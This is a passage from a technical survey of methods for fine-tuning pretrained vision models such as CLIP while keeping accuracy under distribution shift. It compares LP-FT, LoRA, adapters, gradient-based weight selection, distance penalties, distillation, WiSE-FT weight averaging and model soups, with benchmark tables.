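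The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are good, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative. As the features approach the ideal, the error of linear probing under shift approaches zero relative to that of fine-tuning. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error when the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them for the training distribution while linear probing leaves them fixed.

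The assumption about uncovered directions is hard to apply literally, because ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs probably span all of the roughly 150,000 dimensions of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The assumption makes more sense in an approximation where each network weight counts as one input dimension, which the team mentions as a possible extension. The assumption's predictions for real networks therefore need testing.

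Early stopping should not help, since the bound holds throughout training. The team checked this by choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test data itself, which gives fine-tuning an advantage. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Living-17, a set of 17 animal classes whose shifted version shows different kinds of the same animals. Its features moved about 13% further on ID images than on shifted ones.

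### Linear probing before full fine-tuning

The starting error of the final layer, $\varphi$, is the easiest quantity in the bound to change, and linear probing makes it small. The team therefore proposed LP-FT, which does linear probing first and then full fine-tuning. In the small example, linear probing sets $v = 1$, which brings the training error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The team proved that LP-FT has zero error under shift throughout training when the pretrained features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

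They compared the three methods on six fine-tuning sets and ten shifted test sets. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, and ResNet-50s with various kinds of pretraining for the rest. They chose settings by ID accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six ID sets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Mean of ten shifted sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
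| CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10.1, a fresh collection | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 model on STL, another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17, other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30, other kinds of the same objects | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

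On average, LP-FT was almost ten points more accurate than full fine-tuning under shift and no less accurate on ID data. Linear probing's mean lead over full fine-tuning under shift was 6.9 points, but it falls to 5.0 without DomainNet, where the gap was 24 points. The DomainNet training set had only about 20,000 images, and full fine-tuning was also the worst method there on ID data.

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing when the shift was mild, on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, and when the pretrained features were weaker. With MoCo-v1, an older encoder that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 96% on Living-17 and 71% under shift, compared with 92% and 66% for linear probing.

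### CLIP does not fit the explanation well

A zero-shot model already has a good final layer, built from the class names, so fine-tuning need not start from a random one. *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) tested how much the starting layer matters and whether feature distortion explains why CLIP loses accuracy under shift. They tuned three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and on the photographs in DomainNet, starting the final layer from zeros, from a linear probe or from the class names. The table gives their results for ViT-B/16, in per cent.

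| Model | DomainNet photographs | Four other DomainNet styles | ImageNet | Four shifted ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no tuning | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Full, starting from zeros | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| Full, starting from a linear probe (LP-FT) | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Full, starting from class names | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |

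LP-FT had the lowest accuracy under shift of any method in the table, and it also ranked last for the other two model sizes on both data sets. The class-name layer gave the best fine-tuned model in all six cases, but that model still did worse under shift than the untuned model.

Nam and colleagues then found that features on DomainNet moved further for the shifted styles than for the training photographs, the opposite of what the Stanford team had found on Living-17. LP-FT reduced this movement but did not improve accuracy under shift. The accuracy result is the stronger evidence, because distance measures only how far a feature moved, not whether the final layer can still use it.

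The Stanford result on ImageNet is very different from this one, although both teams used CLIP ViT-B/16 and the same four shifted sets. In the Stanford experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 48% and LP-FT about 61%. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, even the model that started from zeros reached 55.6%. The weaker baseline explains part of LP-FT's apparent gain, and differences in how the teams trained probably explain the rest. The evidence supports LP-FT for encoders without a text classifier. For CLIP, the class-name layer is the safer starting point, and *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* also suggests this option.

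Instead of feature distortion, Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's image encoder $F$ and its text encoder $G$. They measure this with an energy gap,

$$\mathrm{EnergyGap} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\left(F_{\theta}(x)\cdot G(t) - F_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot G(t)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the image encoder's weights before and after tuning, $x$ is an image and $t$ is one of 10,000 random strings of text. The gap is large when the same image and text get very different similarity scores after tuning. Across the fine-tuning methods they compared, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy under shift relative to ID accuracy. That is only a correlation, and most of the methods in the comparison work by keeping the model close to the zero-shot one, which would shrink the gap whatever the cause of the robustness. Lipsum-FT, their own method,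 penalises the gap during training.

### Small corrections to frozen weights

If changing the encoder causes the damage, a team can change it less. The three common parameter-efficient methods restrict the update in different ways.

LoRA adds a correction of low rank to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them again. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and a rank of $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ together have 6,144 numbers to train, instead of 589,824.

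An adapter is a small extra module that takes the output of a frozen layer, $z = W_0x$, and adds a correction to it:

$$h = z + U\,\sigma(Dz)$$

where $D$ compresses the output, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $U$ expands the result. An adapter can only recombine what the frozen layer passes on, whereas LoRA's correction starts from the layer's input and can pick up information that $W_0$ discards.

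BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output:

$$h = W_0x + b_0 + \Delta b$$

For the same layer, the bias has 768 numbers. The change $\Delta b$ is the same for every image, but later layers may cause it to affect different images differently.

These methods limit the size and shape of the update, but the gradients still come only from the training images, so the update can still favour those images. Kim and colleagues' experiments show how much protection the restriction alone gives. They tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with two existing adapter designs, AdaptFormer and RepAdapter. Both reached 77.2% on ImageNet and about 48.4% on the five shifted sets. They beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet and under shift, but only roughly matched the zero-shot model under shift. The adapters also used a contrastive loss, which may account for some of the gain.

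### R-Adapter

Kim and colleagues propose R-Adapter, which starts from an adapter without the nonlinear function, placed after the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer in both encoders. Because the adapter is linear, it can be merged into the frozen weights after training, so the final model is no slower than the original. For large training sets, the adapter matrix $W_{\mathrm{adp}}$ has full rank, which is why the method trains 20.5 million weights. For small training sets, it is a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA.

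R-Adapter adds three steps to protect accuracy under shift. During training it switches off each adapter at random, with a probability of 0.2, so the network regularly has to work with the pretrained layer alone. It also keeps a running average of the adapter weights, $\tilde W \leftarrow 0.999\,\tilde W + 0.001\,W_{\mathrm{adp}}$, and uses that average in the final model. After training it multiplies the averaged adapter by a factor $\alpha$, set to 0.5 for classification:

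$$(I + \alpha\tilde W)\,W_0 = (1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,(I + \tilde W)\,W_0$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned layers. Shrinking the adapter is therefore the same as averaging the two models' weights, but without storing a second model.

| CLIP model | Zero-shot (ID / OOD) | Full fine-tuning (ID / OOD) | R-Adapter (ID / OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 / 48.7 | 75.9 / 44.2 | 77.7 / 54.3 |
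| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.4 | 80.7 / 52.8 | 82.0 / 64.8 |

Here ID accuracy is measured on ImageNet, and OOD accuracy is the mean over five shifted sets. R-Adapter beat full fine-tuning by 10 and 12 points under shift, but most of that gain did not come from training fewer weights. Without the three steps and with a standard contrastive loss, the ViT-B/32 version scored 47.7% under shift, a point below the zero-shot model. Shrinking the adapter added 5.8 points when tested alone, and randomly switching it off added 1.9.

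The training loss also mattered. R-Adapter's loss treats all sentences written for a class as correct matches for an image of that class, and adds a margin that pushes wrong matches further away. Keeping the margin but counting only one sentence as correct lowered accuracy under shift from 54.3% to 47.0%. A plausible reason is that the margin then pushed images away from other correct descriptions of their own class.

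### Picking weights by their gradients

LoRA, adapters and BitFit fix in advance which parts of the model can change. Selective fine-tuning uses the training data to choose which existing weights to update. Surgical fine-tuning, which trains one block of layers, is a coarser version suited mainly to adapting a model to shifted images.

Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *SAFT*, choose the weights once, before training. They average the gradient of the loss over the training images,

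$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i;\theta)$$

and train only the weights for which the absolute value of $w$ is largest. Averaging before taking the absolute value gives a low score to a weight that some images would raise and others would lower. After each training step, the method resets all the unselected weights to their pretrained values. It trains 0.1% of CLIP ViT-B/16, or about 150,000 weights out of 150 million.

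Nguyen and colleagues tuned the model on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested it on four shifted sets. The table shows part of their results, in per cent.

| Method | Weights trained | ImageNet | Mean under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 149.6 million | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| LP-FT | 87.2 million | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 0.12 million | 72.7 | 60.5 |
| SAFT | 0.15 million | 72.7 | 61.3 |

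SAFT was 5.15 points more accurate under shift than full fine-tuning, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, on ImageNet-A. LoRA, which doesn't use a gradient score, was 4.3 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. Most of SAFT's benefit therefore seems to come from training very few weights, and its choice of weights added less than a point.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, argue that a large gradient is not enough. A weight may have a large average gradient because it matters a great deal in one kind of image and not at all in others. Their method therefore needs training images from several sources, which they call domains, such as photographs, clip art and paintings. For each domain separately, it finds the weights with the largest gradients and keeps only those that make the list in every domain. It then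 discards weights whose gradients differ too much between domains. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of weight $j$ in domain $i$ and $\bar g_j$ is its mean over the domains, a weight survives when

$$\sum_i (g_{ij} - \bar g_j)^2$$

is no larger than the average of this sum over the remaining candidates. The candidates come only from the first linear layer in the feed-forward part of each transformer block.

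Pan and colleagues tested joint parameter selection on five collections from DomainBed, a standard benchmark. They trained a model on all but one of the domains in a collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. Full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 72.2% accuracy, and joint parameter selection averaged 76.4%. The gain was largest on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures from different places, where accuracy rose from 52.3% to 59.2%. The 76.4% average comes from the best of four versions that differ in how many transformer blocks they select parameters from, and the lowest-scoring version averaged 75.1%.

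On three of the five collections, the method trained an average of about 2,200 of the encoder's 86 million weights, or 0.003%, and scored 88.2%. LoRA scored 87.4% and full fine-tuning 85.0%, so the gradient test again improved on LoRA by less than a point. Standard adapters scored 81.6%, worse than full fine-tuning, so training few weights does not guarantee robustness. The method does not suit a team whose images all come from one source, although a team with several cameras or sites could treat each as a domain.

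### The optimiser can make full fine-tuning look worse

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, dispute the common view that full fine-tuning fails on small training sets because it changes too many weights. They tuned CLIP on 11 data sets with 1 to 16 images per class. Full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps in proportion to the gradient, beat LoRA, SAFT and other parameter-efficient methods. With Adam, the more common optimiser, accuracy often fell far below that of the zero-shot model.

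Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. With very few images, that average is much smaller than it would be on the full training set, so the steps are too large. On three data sets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's, relative to the size of the weights. When Mrabah and colleagues scaled Adam's learning rate so that the first steps matched, its mean accuracy over six data sets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. A lower learning rate or a gradual start also recovered most of the lost accuracy.

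They ran the main comparison at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 20 times the rate Nguyen and colleagues used for SAFT, so some of the collapse would have been easy to avoid. They also used ordinary test images, so the comparison does not show whether full fine-tuning with SGD keeps its accuracy under shift. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning gained almost five points on ImageNet but lost a point under shift. A team should tune the optimiser before concluding that full fine-tuning is unsuitable, but tuning may not remove the loss under shift.

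### Matching the method to the data

The choice depends mainly on how many labelled images the team has and how well the pretrained features suit the task. The starting score, from the class names or a linear probe, is a practical measure of how well the features suit the task. If this score is close to what full fine-tuning achieves on ID images, the task is close to the pretraining data.

| Labelled images | Pretrained features suit the task | Pretrained features suit it poorly |
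|---|---|---|
| Few (roughly 30 per class or fewer) | Keep the class-name layer if there is one, and train LoRA or a small gradient-selected set of weights | Start with a linear probe, then compare LoRA with LP-FT at a low learning rate |
| Many | Train full-rank adapters or the whole encoder, and average with the starting model | Train the whole encoder, starting from a linear probe if there is no text classifier |

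The figure of 30 comes from earlier work that the Stanford team cites. In that work, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing on all 11 data sets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The figure is a rough guide to ID accuracy, not a threshold for robustness. The column for poorly suited features is also only a rough guide. The Stanford team suspected that their encoder's features were poor for the satellite images, yet linear probing still beat full fine-tuning under shift. The results varied widely between runs.

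A model whose training is too restricted has lower ID and OOD accuracy than one with more freedom to change. This happened with the MoCo-v1 linear probe on Living-17. It can happen even when there are few training images. In Kim and colleagues' tests with 16 images per class, R-Adapter with rank 1 scored 71.7% on ImageNet and 61.6% under shift, while the full-rank version scored 73.9% and 62.4%.

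Steps that are too large can also lower both accuracies, as happened with Adam in Mrabah and colleagues' experiments, so the team should first repeat the run at a tenth of the learning rate. If both stay low, it should train more weights, for example by raising LoRA's rank or the share of selected weights, and test each model on the ID and shifted validation images. As long as both accuracies rise, the earlier model was training too few weights. Once ID accuracy rises but OOD accuracy falls, the extra weights are reducing robustness, and the previous setting is better.

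## Limiting how far the weights move, and averaging them afterwards

Most of R-Adapter's gain under shift came from shrinking its correction after training. A team can similarly limit how far a fully fine-tuned model moves from its pretrained weights, either by penalizing the movement during training or by averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained weights afterwards. Averaging needs no change to the training run. Penalties take more work, though they can add to the benefit.

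### Penalties on distance

The oldest of these penalties, L2-SP, adds the squared distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

With learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ of the ordinary loss, each training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g - \eta\lambda(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The last term pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value by the same fraction of the distance it has moved. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from what the model learned in pretraining.

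L2-SP applies one strength $\lambda$ to the whole network, although some layers may need to change more than others. TPGM, the trainable projected gradient method, gives each layer $l$ its own limit $\gamma_l$. A layer that has moved further than its limit returns to it along a straight line:

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_{0,l} + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma_l}{\|\theta_l - \theta_{0,l}\|}\right)(\theta_l - \theta_{0,l})$$

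If a layer's weights have moved twice as far as their limit, the result is the average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. TPGM learns the limits by gradient descent on held-out images from the fine-tuning source. These images contain no distribution shift, so the learned limits tend to be tight only where that also helps ID accuracy.

SPD, selective projection decay, decides at every step which layers to restrain. It takes an ordinary training step, which moves a layer from $\theta_l$ to $\tilde\theta_l$, and looks at the sign of $-g_l \cdot (\theta_l - \theta_{0,l})$. A positive value means that the loss still falls in the direction the layer has been travelling, and the layer keeps its new weights. A negative value means that the gradient now points back towards the start, and then

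$$\theta_l \leftarrow \tilde\theta_l - \lambda\, r_l\,(\tilde\theta_l - \theta_{0,l}), \qquad r_l = \frac{\max(0,\ \tilde d_l - d_l)}{\tilde d_l}$$

where $d_l$ and $\tilde d_l$ are the layer's distances from $\theta_{0,l}$ before and after the step. With $\lambda = 1$ the layer goes back to the distance it had before.

### Keeping the link to the text encoder

Two other methods use CLIP's text encoder. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's contrastive pretraining loss. The user turns each image's class name into a sentence, and training makes the image more similar to its own sentence than to the others in the batch. Training updates both encoders, and the tuned text encoder produces the final classification layer.

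Kim and colleagues point out that when two images in a batch belong to the same class, this loss treats each one's sentence as a wrong match for the other. With 512 images per batch and 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images share a class with another image in the batch. R-Adapter's loss avoids this because it counts every sentence for the right class as a match.

Lipsum-FT keeps the text encoder frozen and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. The penalty is half the energy gap defined in the previous section, estimated at each step on the training images and a sample of random strings. The penalty limits changes in the image features only along directions in which texts differ, so the image encoder can still change in other ways.

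The random text matters more than the form of the penalty. CAR-FT, an earlier method, also compares the tuned and original models through the text encoder, but it uses a fixed set of sentences about an image's context. When Nam and colleagues modified CAR-FT, replacing its loss with a squared error added 1.2 points on DomainNet's infographics, replacing its fixed sentences with random text added 2.5, and making both changes added 2.7.

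### Distillation from the zero-shot model

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the zero-shot model, and the fine-tuned model is trained to match both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions on the training images. Nam and colleagues compared this with the other penalties on CLIP ViT-B/16, averaging five runs per method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

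| Method | DomainNet photographs | Four other DomainNet styles | ImageNet | Four shifted ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 88.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Distillation | 88.6 | 56.3 | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| CAR-FT | 88.9 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 59.4 |
| Running average of the weights | 88.9 | 58.0 | 83.0 | 58.0 |
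| Lipsum-FT | 89.0 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 62.7 |

None of the methods lowered ID accuracy. L2-SP barely helped under shift. Only Lipsum-FT clearly beat the zero-shot model on the ImageNet sets, though not on all of them. It was 2.2 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A and slightly below it on ImageNet-R and on DomainNet's paintings and sketches.

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compare these penalties in a simplified model where the image encoder is a single matrix $W$ and the text encoder is frozen. Let $P$ project onto the directions in which the training images vary, and let $W_\star$ be the smallest matrix that fits the new task. Training from the pretrained $W_0$ then ends at

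$$W_{\mathrm{plain}} = W_0(I - P) + W_\star, \qquad W_{\mathrm{distil}} = W_0\left(I - \frac{P}{1+\lambda}\right) + \frac{W_\star}{1+\lambda}$$

As with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear classifier, plain fine-tuning replaces the old weights only in the directions that the training images cover. Distillation mixes old and new weights in those directions, in proportions set by its strength $\lambda$. The weighted mean of the original and plainly fine-tuned weights, $(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_{\mathrm{plain}}$, equals $W_0(I - \alpha P) + \alpha W_\star$, which is the distilled solution when $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. In this model, distillation at $\lambda = 1$ therefore gives the same matrix as an equal average of the weights before and after plain fine-tuning.

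L2-SP mixes the pretrained weights with the new solution in proportions that differ by direction. In a direction where the training images vary by an amount $s$ (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the images), the new solution's share is $s/(s+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, that share is 90% where $s = 9$ and 9% where $s = 0.1$. A direction with $s = 0$ keeps its pretrained weights exactly, as it does under the other two methods. This follows from the formula given by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, although they describe L2-SP as blending all directions.

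They also tested the methods on a small nonlinear model, pretrained to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned on digits whose colour mostly revealed the label. Plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. The drop was about 14 points with L2-SP and about 2 with distillation.

### Teachers that move

A fixed teacher restrains the model throughout training, even where the new task requires a change. Some methods therefore update the teacher as the model trains. CaRot (2024) combines contrastive training with a teacher whose weights are an exponential moving average of the model's, and adds a penalty on the encoder's spectrum to improve calibration. The contribution of the early weights to this average shrinks quickly. With a decay of 0.999 per step over 25,000 steps, the first tenth of training contributes almost nothing to the final teacher, which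 by then nearly matches the model and no longer restrains it.

TRACER replaces this with an average over the whole run. The weights at position $\tau$ in training, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, count in proportion to

$$\kappa(\tau) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

which is largest at the two ends. By the end of training, the first tenth of the steps supplies about 20% of the teacher and the last tenth another 20%. The model learns from the contrastive loss and from the teacher's features and similarity scores. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues measured the gap between teacher and model during training, and it stayed larger and steadier than with an exponential average.

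On CLIP ViT-B/16, TRACER reached 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.1% on five shifted sets, while CaRot reached 83.2% and 62.5%. On ViT-L/14, TRACER was 1.2 points better under shift and 0.7 points worse on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, the two were level under shift. TRACER's advantage under shift on the two transformers partly reflects a different balance between accuracy and robustness, since it was less accurate than CaRot on ImageNet in both cases.

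### Averaging with the zero-shot model

WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, needs only the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 (the zero-shot model) and 1 (the fine-tuned model). The table gives percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16 after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. The third column is the mean over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

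| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Mean under shift | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 |

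As $\alpha$ increases from 0 (the zero-shot model), accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift both rise at first. By $\alpha = 0.2$, the model has more than 60% of the ImageNet gain from fine-tuning and is 4.4 points better under shift. Accuracy under shift peaks at 0.4 and ImageNet accuracy at about 0.7, after which both fall. At every tested value from 0.5 to 0.8, the averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Accuracy peaks at a higher $\alpha$ on images that resemble the fine-tuning data more closely. The peak is at 0.7 on ImageNet-V2 and between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

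Training the whole encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 had lowered its accuracy under shift by four points. Averaging its weights with those of the zero-shot model at $\alpha = 0.5$ made the fully tuned model more accurate than the one with only a new final layer, both on ImageNet (86.8% against 83.7%) and under shift (76.9% against 75.9%).

Mixing can help even when the zero-shot model is weak at the task. On the WILDS satellite task, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, an equal mix of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights raised accuracy in the worst region from 46.0% to 49.5% and lowered ID accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the wildlife task, the mix raised the shifted score (macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally) from 39.9 to 46.1, and the ID score rose too. However, an equal mix was not always enough to match the zero-shot model. On one set of video frames, a model with a new final layer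 scored 66.5% and the equal mix scored 89.7%, still six points below the zero-shot model.

A running average of the weights that starts from $\theta_0$ has much the same effect during training. After $T$ steps with decay $\beta$, the starting weights still hold a share $\beta^T$ of the average. Over 25,000 steps, that share is 8% for a decay of 0.9999 and 78% for 0.99999. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the decay moved the model along the WiSE-FT curve. Lower learning rates, shorter training, early stopping and L2 penalties of every strength they tried all gave models below the curve.

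### Why the average can beat both models

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, the scores are a linear function of the changed weights, so averaging the two models' weights is exactly the same as averaging their scores. Suppose the zero-shot model puts the right class of a sketch 3 points ahead and the fine-tuned model puts it 1 point behind. An equal mix puts it 1 point ahead. If the roles are reversed on a photograph, the mix is right there too.

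Mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because they make different mistakes and each has wider margins on the images it handles well. Wortsman and colleagues counted the images on which the two models disagreed and the mix matched one of them. The mix matched the zero-shot model more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, and the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet.

When the whole encoder has changed, the scores are no longer linear in the weights, and averaging the weights of two networks normally produces a network that performs badly. If the two were trained from separate random starts, their average does no better than random guessing, partly because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. If the first unit detects stripes in one network and wheels in the other, the averaged unit detects neither properly.

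A fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights, so its units still correspond. If the weights have moved only a little, the scores change almost linearly along the line between the two models:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(x,\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(x,\theta_1)$$

and the argument about complementary mistakes carries over approximately. Averaging the outputs of the two full networks does give a similar curve, at twice the compute in use.

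Researchers say that two models are linearly connected when accuracy stays high on the straight line between their weights. For models of unequal accuracy, Wortsman and colleagues use the condition

$$\mathrm{acc}(\theta) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_1)$$

The right-hand side is the expected accuracy of sending each image at random to one of the two models. For ViT-B/16 at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 74.8% on ImageNet and 56.0% under shift, about seven points below the averaged model's accuracy on each. The condition held at every $\alpha$ on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. Why fine-tuning leaves such a path between the two models is still an open problem.

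### Model soups

A model soup averages several fine-tuned models that started from the same pretrained weights but used different training settings, such as the learning rate or the random seed. A uniform soup takes the plain mean of all of them:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{soup}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

One bad model can lower the accuracy of the averaged model. A greedy soup reduces this risk by ranking the models by accuracy on ID validation images. It starts with the best model and adds each of the others in turn only if doing so improves the averaged model's validation accuracy. The greedy soup therefore cannot do worse than the best single model on those images.

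Suppose each model ends at $\theta_0 + s + e_k$, where $s$ is a change common to all the runs and $e_k$ is particular to one. Averaging the models shrinks the $e_k$ parts but leaves $s$ unchanged, so if fine-tuning on photographs moves every model in the same harmful direction, a soup cannot undo that. WiSE-FT shrinks both parts, so the two kinds of averaging can work together. Model Stock, a related method, averages a few fine-tuned models with the pretrained one. In the *TRACER* comparison on ViT-B/16, it had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 84.1%, and its accuracy on four shifted sets was 62.4%.

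Nam and colleagues built soups and ensembles greedily, with at most four models in an ensemble. The soups did better than the ensembles, which average outputs and need up to four times the compute at inference. Soups of Lipsum-FT models improved both ID accuracy and accuracy under shift. WiSE-FT and TPGM also raised accuracy under shift when applied to a Lipsum-FT model, so averaging still helped after training with the penalty.

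### A 2026 comparison on CLIP ViT-B/32

Chopra and colleagues ran several of these methods under the same prompts and training schedule. The ID column is ImageNet accuracy. The last column is the OOD average over only ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out the eight data sets with other classes.

| Method | ID | OOD | Three shifted sets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.35 | 57.44 | 55.58 |
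| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86 | 56.59 | 55.98 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20 | 58.05 | 56.06 |
| FLYP | 72.15 | 55.32 | 56.27 |
| TPGM | 74.13 | 57.56 | 56.90 |
| SPD | 73.68 | 57.53 | 56.59 |

WiSE-FT has the best OOD average, but it is only 0.6 points above the untuned model and 1.5 above plain fine-tuning. On the three shifted sets, the best method beats plain fine-tuning by only 0.9 points. WiSE-FT drops from first to fourth there, almost level with plain fine-tuning, and FLYP rises from last to third. FLYP's OOD average is low because it did poorly on data sets with other classes, such as Stanford Cars, where it scored 18 points below the zero-shot model. This may be because its text encoder had been trained on ImageNet's class names.

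The difference between two models on these three sets has a standard error of about 0.3 points, as calculated earlier. The 0.3-point gap between TPGM and SPD could therefore be due to chance, and the 0.9-point gap between TPGM and plain fine-tuning is probably real but small.

How each group sets up a method makes a larger difference, as shown earlier by the gap between the WiSE-FT scores that Kim and colleagues and Chopra and colleagues reported. Part of that gap may come from $\alpha$, the share of the fine-tuned model in the average. Chopra and colleagues report that the fine-tuned weights lay at a relative distance of 0.38 from the pretrained ones and the WiSE-FT weights at 0.08. If both figures come from the same run, $\alpha$ was about 0.2, which would also explain the low ImageNet accuracy. It would not explain why WiSE-FT scored five points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R,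 because Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy on that set was above the zero-shot level at every $\alpha$ they tested up to 0.55.

A small standard deviation across seeds is not enough to show which method is better. *TRACER* reports two ImageNet-A accuracies for LP-FT with the same model, 49.3% in one place and 46.3% in another, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3 over three seeds. Matching results in different papers are also not always independent. The *TRACER* results for plain fine-tuning, L2-SP and Lipsum-FT match those of Nam and colleagues on every ImageNet test set after rounding, which would be unlikely if they came from separate training runs.

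The main *TRACER* comparisons also leave out WiSE-FT. In the table above, WiSE-FT scores 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the five shifted sets at $\alpha = 0.5$, about a point below TRACER on each. At an ImageNet accuracy of 82.6%, close to TRACER's, it scores 61.4% under shift, which would put TRACER about 2.7 points ahead. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups started from different fine-tuning recipes. Showing that one method is a point better than another requires the full curve for each, from the same starting model and with the same tuning effort.

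### Choosing $\alpha$ and the penalty without shifted labels

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. For their two main CLIP models, the best single value beat this choice by at most 0.5 points on the average of the five shifted sets. The loss from using $\alpha = 0.5$ could be larger on individual sets, up to 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

A team can improve on the default $\alpha$ with ID validation images, because testing another value requires no training. ID accuracy changes little near its maximum, so a good rule is to take the smallest $\alpha$ whose ID accuracy is within one point of that maximum. For ViT-B/16 this gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and 63.0% accuracy under shift, against a best of 63.5%. For ViT-L/14 it gives 0.4 and 77.3%, against a best of 77.4%. Taking the $\alpha$ with the highest ID accuracy favours the fine-tuned model too much.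 For ViT-B/16 it gives 0.7 and 60.6% under shift, almost three points below the best. Two models are weak evidence for the one-point margin, and a team that expects mostly shifted images should accept a larger ID loss.

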